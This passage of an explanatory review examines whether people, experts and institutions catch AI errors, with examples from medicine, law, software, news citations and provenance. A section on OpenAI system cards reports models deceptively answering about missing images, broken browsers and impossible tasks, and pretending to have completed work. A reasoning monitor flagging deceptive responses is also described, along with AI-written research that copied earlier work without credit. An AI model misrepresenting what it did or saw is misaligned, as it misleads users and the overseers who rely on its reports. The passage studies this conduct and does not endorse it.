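In all of these experiments, either people had little opportunity to check an answer elsewhere or the researchers did not know whether they had checked. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to using them, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants used them. The acceptance rates therefore mostly describe people who relied only on their own knowledge and reasoning, whereas someone using a chatbot at home can check the answer online.

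Yazan and colleagues let people check a chatbot's answers online, and put a search button under the chatbot. Of their 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 54 for some, and 63 for none. This much checking counts against the idea that people simply accept whatever a chatbot tells them. But everyone in the study had agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed knew that the researchers could see whether they checked.

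People who opened more ordinary websites to check were no more likely to answer correctly. This may be because the questions had misleading answers online, and the researchers used the most common one in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For instance, one question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which many websites also give. In the formula for undetected errors, *v* was high but *d* was low. Chatbots that search the web can easily make such mistakes, since they draw on the same misleading pages.

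Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have been better at such questions anyway.

### When people trust the AI too little

Some people trusted the chatbot too little. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were less likely to agree with its answer, whether it was right or wrong. They avoided some errors but also rejected correct answers, and did slightly worse overall. When asked how they had decided, 31 participants said they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 said they trusted them by default.

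Yazan and colleagues also think distrustful participants who preferred web search for every question under-relied on the chatbot. That seems harsh, given that it was wrong half the time. Someone who checks every answer and accepts the right ones has not under-relied on the chatbot, even though the checking took time.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who consulted the chatbot when it was correct rejected its answer only 7.3% of the time. Participants lost more by not consulting it. Across all the puzzles for which the chatbot had the right answer, they did not consult it on about 46% and answered 29% incorrectly. Failing to consult it doesn't count as under-reliance, because people can't reject an answer they haven't seen. By this measure, participants lost more by not using the chatbot when it was right than by following it when it was wrong. But they could not have known in advance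 when it would be right, and someone who followed it every time would have solved about half the puzzles, almost exactly the share that participants solved.

Older research suggested that people would show more of this caution. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate (a weight of advice of roughly 0.33). Shaw and Nave cite evidence that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake. Chatbot users may behave differently because a chatbot argues for its answer, while the advice in many older experiments was just a number. The comparison between conversations and one-line messages supports this explanation.

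### Chatbots that speak for an organisation

Shaw and Nave's participants were solving puzzles for researchers, and employees or customers may behave differently, though Wharton Executive Education (2026) tells managers that the findings have significant implications for them. Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund has money at stake, which should encourage checking, but may also assume that the airline has approved whatever its chatbot says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

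In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies for evidence on how people use the chatbots that companies, hospitals, universities and public bodies now run. They found very few direct studies in real settings, so most of the 18 come from related settings such as AI-assisted search and simulated advice. They conclude that it is still unclear how readily customers accept unchecked answers from an organisation's chatbot.

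Blanchard and colleagues also separate scepticism (noticing that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it) from reliance. By their classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Most of the studies therefore cannot show whether someone who accepted a wrong answer never doubted it, doubted it but did not check, or checked and missed the error.

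People sometimes accept a wrong answer even when they doubt it. Blanchard and colleagues describe one study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, in which 77 people did quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a chatbot that gave them some plausible misinformation. The people who over-relied most often copied whole paragraphs, and some hesitated over false information but accepted it anyway. A company that wants its customers to catch errors would need to know whether they fail to notice them or notice them and carry on, and which subjects make them more careful. None of the 18 studies varied the subject, so they cannot show whether people check a refund rule more carefully than a shop's opening hours.

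## Do experts and institutions catch the errors?

Experts catch more of an AI's mistakes than beginners do, but in most trials they still miss many. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors a case with a known diagnosis and include some wrong advice. In an institution, supervisors and clients can also check an output, but they too have missed invented court cases and references.

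### Doctors who get wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations, and the other half had access to versions with errors deliberately added in three of the six cases. The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and their top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time. The group with altered recommendations scored 73.3%, and their top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time.

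These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice still made the right diagnosis about 62% of the time on the other three, though the errors often misled them.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research, that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician in the trial had taken it. The trial also compares flawed advice with good advice, not with no advice. In a similar trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians in Pakistan scored 71.4% if they had access to a language model and 42.6% if they did not. The two trials may have used different cases, so their scores may not be directly comparable. Still, a physician might do better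 with an AI that is wrong in half of the cases than with no AI.

Sánchez describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice did much more damage. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
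|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Even so, the very experienced radiologists correctly read fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The readings didn't affect any patients, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. It's unclear how the higher error rate affected the results. Radiologists might have grown suspicious after a few bad suggestions, in which case the experiment understates the problem, or they might have had more chances to be misled.

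When an AI fails to flag a problem, experts can also make errors of omission, missing things they would have caught unaided. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The study was small and deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

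In a dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians resisted bad AI advice much better than the public did. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. The explanations raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

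Xu suggests that a physician can test an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person treats it as part of the evidence. But physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. This may partly explain why the radiologists, who saw a suggested rating with each mammogram, did so badly.

Wrong advice from a human expert may mislead doctors about as much as wrong advice from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

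### Medical students and misleading explanations

Xu and colleagues found that medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced physicians did. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. One group had no help, one had correct AI explanations, and one had explanations the researchers had made plausible but wrong.

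*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) reports that students without help answered 21% of the questions correctly, those with correct explanations 23%, and those with misleading explanations 9%. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students with correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while students with misleading explanations were about equally confident in both.

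Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm novices more than correct ones help them. When students with misleading explanations got a question wrong, they had picked the option the explanation supported 70% of the time. This works out to about 64% of all their answers, compared with about 20% in the group without help.

It is harder to understand why correct explanations didn't help. If students followed whatever explanation they read, correct explanations should have raised their accuracy to about 64% too, but it rose by only two points. Perhaps the correct explanations were less explicit about which option to choose. The questions were also extremely hard for these students, given that guessing among five options yields 20% accuracy. Members of the public in Xu's study did benefit from correct explanations, so the asymmetry that Teng and colleagues found may be specific to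 their materials.

### Good advice that experts turn down

Experts can also err by rejecting an AI's correct answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted both kinds of mistake. In their study, 46 physicians, nearly all fully trained, each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They answered each question on their own, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change theirs. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without it.

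When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. So physicians rejected about 36% of the good corrections and accepted about 35% of the bad ones. Because CORA was usually right, they missed more good corrections (61) than they gave up right answers (17).

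CORA was right on about 87.5% of these questions. A physician who accepted all its answers would have scored about five points higher than these physicians did, and one who always knew whether to believe CORA or their own answer would have scored 94%. The physicians had some idea of when to believe CORA, but they relied heavily on its citations to decide. In 15 of the 17 cases where they gave up a right answer, they had judged that at least one cited source supported the wrong one.

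Sánchez describes an even clearer example of good advice going unused, a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this. The trained physicians in Pakistan gained far more from a language model, perhaps because of their training or because they scored so low without it.

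In more ordinary clinical cases, the gains also seem to outweigh the losses. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced residents looked for fractures with the help of an AI. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in working clinics, where researchers compared notes by doctors who had an AI's assessment with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the doctors probably weren't copying the AI's assessments, but this doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes.

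Experts may do better if they know which answers to doubt. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, though the true difference could be from about 1 to 14 points.

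### Does the ability to check fade with use?

Colonoscopy offers a test of Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they no longer use. Many clinics now use an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and doctors measure the quality of these examinations by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom they find at least one.

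Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, at four centres in Poland. As Sánchez recounts, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom the endoscopists found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This result is worrying, but the study was observational. Once a clinic has an AI system, someone has to choose which patients to examine without it, and those patients may be less likely to have adenomas. The analysis adjusted for some differences between patients, including age and sex, but could not rule out others, or a change over time unrelated to AI.

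*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced endoscopists** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
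| **Experienced endoscopists** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was reliably better or worse than before. The experienced group's results are precise enough to make a loss as large as the one in Poland unlikely, at least for polyps of this size. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, so the endoscopists in Poland could have been missing mainly small ones.

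The studies also differed in timing. In Poland, endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided performance, whereas in Norway they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think that any loss of skill may therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. That would reassure a clinic that gives up its AI system, but most clinics will presumably keep theirs.

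Neither study measured how well endoscopists catch the AI's mistakes. Endoscopists who find fewer polyps unaided probably also notice fewer of those the AI fails to mark, but the present evidence doesn't show that using AI makes experts unable to check it.

### How invented sources get through institutions

Court filings show how institutions can miss mistakes in an output even when several people handle it before it does any damage. Having several people involved would seem to make it more likely that someone catches a mistake than in a research trial, where a doctor usually works alone.

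In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, a New York law firm filed the brief mentioned in the opening section, which cited six invented cases. The lawyer who did the research could have looked the cases up, but he later told the court that he hadn't thought ChatGPT could make cases up. When he doubted one of them, he asked ChatGPT whether it was real. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases, because he trusted the lawyer who had found them. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 fine, partly because the two lawyers had kept defending the cases after others questioned them.

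The problem continued after the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material, and by 2026 it had more than a thousand entries.

Consultants and governments have made the same mistake. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on an automated system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte could have checked the references before delivering the report, and the government department could have checked them before publishing it. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book she had not written. In 2026, South Africa's government withdrew a draft national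 policy on AI because its references also included invented sources.

Catching these errors took no special skill. Anyone can search for the title of a case or a book, and an invented one usually won't turn up. In the formula for undetected errors, *d* was close to 1, but *v* was close to 0 at each step. One likely reason is that each person could assume someone earlier had checked. A partner who signs a brief relies on the lawyer who wrote it, and a client who pays a large firm for a report expects the firm to have checked its footnotes. Adding another reviewer helps little if they make the same assumption.

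Sometimes the people who use a system have no practical way to find its errors. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who compared its warnings with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot work out these figures. The hospitals could have compared alerts with outcomes in their own records before relying on the program, and its developer could have arranged an independent test before selling it.

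Even people who build AI systems skip such checks. In *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), Marai, Baaden and colleagues recall seeing clinicians trust a system's predictions unconditionally when Marai's team knew some of them were wrong. They also admit that her group uses a third-party program to identify cells without having checked how well it has been validated, because it works reasonably well for their needs. Both examples are anecdotal.

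### Software and mathematics

Software companies should be among the first to suffer if unchecked AI output were generally full of errors, because AI now writes so much of their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

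This counts against the idea that faster work must be sloppier. People have many ways to notice a software mistake, because programs crash, automatic tests fail and customers complain. If the AI had produced twice as many serious faults per change, the company would probably have had to undo a larger share of its changes.

But developers revert a change only after someone has found a fault in it, and they often repair the fault with another change instead. The share of reverted changes can also stay the same while quality falls. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, and developers find and revert a fifth of those, or 2% of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 20%, but overworked developers find and revert only a tenth of the faulty changes, they still revert 2% of all changes, while the share with an unreverted fault rises from 8% to 18%.

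Reverts are also a poor measure of hidden faults. A change that leaves a security hole can work perfectly until somebody attacks it. Since output doubled, a constant share of reverts means the number of reverted changes doubled too. The result from He and colleagues is good evidence that AI did not cause a surge of obvious failures at this company, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

A wrong proof causes no visible failure, but a careful reader can in principle find the mistake without outside information. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error.

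The company withdrew 3 of the 722 manuscripts within a day, but that doesn't mean only 0.4% were wrong, because hardly anyone can have read more than a small part of the collection by then. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, which leaves about 400 that people have to check in other ways. The quick withdrawal suggests that some errors in mathematics are found very fast when the results are public and interesting enough for experts to look at them closely.

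Less famous results may wait much longer for a reader. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University describe having AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, work on several fields of optimisation and physical science for a few weeks. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. The agents produced material for 45 potential papers, 22 of them complete drafts, as well as eight proposals for laboratory research. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week.

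Gusev and Bernal Neira released the whole collection before reviewing it, and said so. They estimate that a full review would take them months. They released it partly so that readers could check the claims and repeat the experiment in their own fields, and partly so that research institutions would start discussing the backlog now, since models improve faster than institutions change. They think scientific publishing assumes that authors have checked their own work before anyone else sees it, and that this assumption fails when one person can produce more than they can read.

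The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and the agents had already found and corrected some major errors themselves. A fresh agent with no memory of the work checked each result, and agents running one company's model often checked the output of agents running another's. A computer has also verified some of the proofs, although the researchers had not yet confirmed that the verified statements match what the drafts claim. The agents also found errors in other people's work. One of their machine-checked results is that an already posted analysis of a quantum computing method fails in two places.

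The experiment gives some reason to think that AI can do part of the checking, but Gusev and Bernal Neira acknowledge that it doesn't show how much of the unread material is sound. They expect the drafts to fare about as well as a batch of papers by human researchers, some of which would not survive review.

Releasing unchecked work is much less harmful when the authors say that they have not checked it, because readers then know that they need to check it themselves. But someone who finds one of the drafts through a search engine may not see the warning, only what looks like a finished paper with proofs, references and perhaps a simulated referee report. Other researchers spend considerable time checking AI output. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

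### Where errors come to light

We cannot estimate how often institutions miss AI errors from court cases and withdrawn reports, because these include only the errors that somebody caught. If readers catch half of all invented citations, a thousand known cases imply a thousand unnoticed ones, but if they catch one in a hundred, the same thousand cases imply 99,000 unnoticed ones. We also do not know how many people used AI for similar work without making this mistake, so the problem could be rare or very common.

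The cases do show when errors come to light. Some become obvious because they break something, as when a program crashes. Others are found because somebody has a reason to look and an easy way to check. A lawyer who discovers that the other side has cited a case that doesn't exist gains an immediate advantage, and the search takes minutes. A consultancy's client has no opponent to check the work for it, and may have hired the consultancy because it lacked the expertise or time to do the research itself.

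Errors in medicine can take years to surface. A patient whose adenoma is missed feels no different at first, and if it turns into cancer, a doctor at another hospital may treat it. The original endoscopist may never hear about the mistake and so can't learn from it. Legal claims are also slow. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service had only just received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

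A slow field can still find its errors if somebody looks for them. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The researchers then waited to see how many cancers appeared between screenings, since some of these would be cancers the readers had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the reduced workload does not seem to have led to more missed cancers, a result no radiologist could have learned from their own patients.

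Even within one field, some errors are found sooner than others. A judge's clerk can expose an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to find out that a brief misrepresents it. A programmer will learn of a crash the same day, while a security hole may stay in the code for years. The errors that become public are therefore probably the easiest to catch, and an institution that looks up every citation could still be missing the harder ones.

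## Can users tell where an output came from?

People can seldom tell from an AI's output alone where it came from. Suppose a chatbot summarises a company's annual report and adds three footnotes. The reader may not know whether the footnotes lead to real pages that support the summary, whether the chatbot opened the report at all, or whose idea any clever analysis was. If a colleague forwards the summary, the reader may not know that an AI wrote it. These are separate questions, and good evidence on one does little to settle the others. For example, a chatbot can cite a real and relevant page that it never used.

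### Do the cited sources exist and support the answer?

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a chatbot's citations can fail. The chatbot may cite a page that merely repeats the original source, attribute a made-up statement to a real source, or make up the source itself, as happened in the court filings described earlier.

People seem to trust an answer more when it has citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with unrelated links from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues estimate that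 relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and irrelevant ones by about 0.13.

The gap between those two estimates is probably mostly chance. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over one, which they did for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the other answers, irrelevant citations looked exactly like relevant ones, so their irrelevance can't have affected trust. If citations raise trust at all, irrelevant ones should raise it about as much as relevant ones until users check them.

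But if chance can produce a gap that large, the main result is also less certain than it seems. The analysis treats the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so the estimates look more precise than they are.

ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers then ran the answer through a search engine and cited the top results. So even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers, though they may well support them.

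Participants who looked at a citation tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because people look when they already have doubts. Those who found an irrelevant link did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions. Hovering over a citation number shows only a web address, so participants read a cited page for at most 9.8% of the answers with citations.

Outside the laboratory, people open sources even less often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to be tracked. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, though the true figure may be slightly higher because Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary. They also clicked on ordinary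 search results less often when there was a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15%, but searches that produce a summary are more often phrased as questions and may need less reading.

People say they click much more often than this. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of the people who saw AI answers in search results said they consistently clicked through to the sources. Differences between the people surveyed and the people tracked can hardly explain a gap between 33% and 1%. Most likely, many people remember the times they clicked and forget the times they didn't.

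Surveys about chatbots therefore call for the same caution. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, puts the figure at 42% among people who use chatbots for news. These people may check more than most, because they tend to be unusually interested in news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), those who click through from a chatbot are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the story or learn about its source.

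Most readers don't check AI answers as closely as professional journalists did for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. According to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sources. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in an average of about 35% of theirs.

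Some of these problems matter more than others. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists both links that don't exist and sources that are merely hard to open. The journalists who graded the answers work for organizations that compete with these products for readers, and the EBU wants regulators to enforce the law more strictly against AI companies. This doesn't justify dismissing the results, but graders with no stake in the dispute might have been more lenient with some answers.

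The figures are also more than a year old. In an earlier BBC study, recalled in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), more than half of the answers contained significant errors, and chatbots had altered or made up about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. The EBU and BBC saw some improvement between the two studies, although the methods differed. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still quoted the October 2025 results. All four companies have replaced their models since then, so the rates may well be lower now.

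If readers opened the sources of such answers as rarely as Pew's participants did, *v* in the formula for undetected errors would be about 0.01, and readers would find at most one bad citation in a hundred by opening sources. They might find more if bad citations looked suspicious, but a well-known name can make a bad citation look less suspicious. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that found people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. A chatbot that wrongly credits a claim to a respected newspaper could therefore make the claim more convincing.

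Using a search engine instead of a chatbot isn't always safer. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. The test did not measure whether the chatbots' citations were accurate, but it suggests that a reader who searches the web instead may see more falsehoods.

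A chatbot can mislead people even when all its facts are correct, so checking each fact would not reveal the problem. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories.

### Did the system do what it implies?

If someone asks about a chart but the image fails to upload, a chatbot should reply that there is no image. OpenAI tested this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

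OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or completely impossible, and rewarded it for admitting this. It also tested its models with a web browser that returned only errors and with programming tasks they could not complete. It counted how often a response was deceptive, meaning that it misrepresented the model's reasoning or what the model had done. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives results for the next two models.

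| What was wrong with the task | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict answer format | 87%* | 9%* | 34% | 89% |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | – | – | 34% | 54% |
| Broken browser | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible programming task | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

\* OpenAI did not separate strict and lenient formats in August.

The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 may only reflect a change in what OpenAI counted. In August it counted only responses classified as deceptive, while in December it counted every attempt to answer a question about a missing image. But OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the same test, and GPT-5.2 did much worse. OpenAI attributes this partly to prompts that demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to mention that the image was missing. GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1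 when the format was lenient, though.

It is debatable whether a bare number counts as deception when the prompt allowed nothing else, but it can still do harm. Companies often use prompts like this to feed a model's answers into other software, which will store a made-up number just as it would a real one.

GPT-5.2 did better in ordinary use, where an automated monitor that reads the models' reasoning flagged 1.6% of its responses as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. At GPT-5.2's rate, someone who gets 20 responses a day would get a flagged one about every three days, although some of these would be minor. A model can evidently improve on common requests and get worse on an unusual one, so months of honest answers don't show that a chatbot will tell the user when a file is missing.

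OpenAI has since put more weight on prompts that resemble ordinary use, as in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used this method and found GPT-5.5 better than GPT-5.4 in some categories of deception and worse in others. GPT-5.5 seemed to make up facts more often, but OpenAI suspects that the way it removes personal details from conversations caused false alarms. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks and found that Astra, a later model, pretended to have completed work much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

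A summary of a 300-page contract is harder to check than an answer about a chart, which the user can at least look at. Contracts of the same kind resemble each other, so a chatbot that received only the first ten pages could write a summary that fits most of the rest. The user would have to read the contract to discover that the chatbot hadn't seen it all, and they asked for a summary to avoid that work.

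### Is the idea somebody else's?

People can be wrong about where a correct output came from. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, also a mathematician. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened, and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published.

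GPT-5's search was still useful, because even Bloom had not known about these papers. GPT-5 had not presented the solutions as its own. Other OpenAI researchers had earlier described the work as a literature search, and the misunderstanding arose when Weil retold it. The solutions were correct, so checking the mathematics would not have revealed that they came from existing papers.

AI has since solved open problems on its own. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Mathematicians had worked on this problem for decades, so they would almost certainly have known about an earlier solution. Showing that an idea is new is much harder when few people work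 on the subject.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. The experts found that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased earlier work, matching its method point by point, or borrowed significantly from it. These documents did not credit the originals and had passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that wrote them. Gupta and Pruthi also found that automatic detectors were bad at catching ideas that a model had plagiarised on purpose. This may be because the detectors mostly compare wording, and a model can change every sentence while keeping the method.

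Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel and feasible such ideas were. An expert who hasn't read the original may sincerely rate a copy as novel, and only someone with a reason to search for the original is likely to find it. Gupta and Pruthi's experts had a reason to search, but they could have missed originals they didn't know or read too much into chance resemblances, so the true share could be higher or lower than 24%. The figure also doesn't show that AI borrows more than people do, since human researchers recycle old ideas too, sometimes without realising it. The systems Gupta and Pruthi tested are now old.

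How much this matters depends on what the user wants. A student who submits a proposal the AI copied could be accused of plagiarism without ever having seen the original. An engineer who only needs a working method may even be safer with a copied one, because somebody has already tried it.

### Did an AI make it?

Close reading is a poor way to tell whether an AI wrote a text. An experiment described earlier showed that people tend to assume the more readable of two texts is the human's, when it is usually the AI's. Developers have therefore tried to attach evidence of origin to the output, mainly with content credentials and watermarks.

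Content credentials are a signed record of how someone made a file. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and many other organisations support a common standard for them, known as C2PA. It works like this:

1. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator writes a record of how it made the file, stating for example that an AI generated the image.
2. The program computes a *hash* of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the record.
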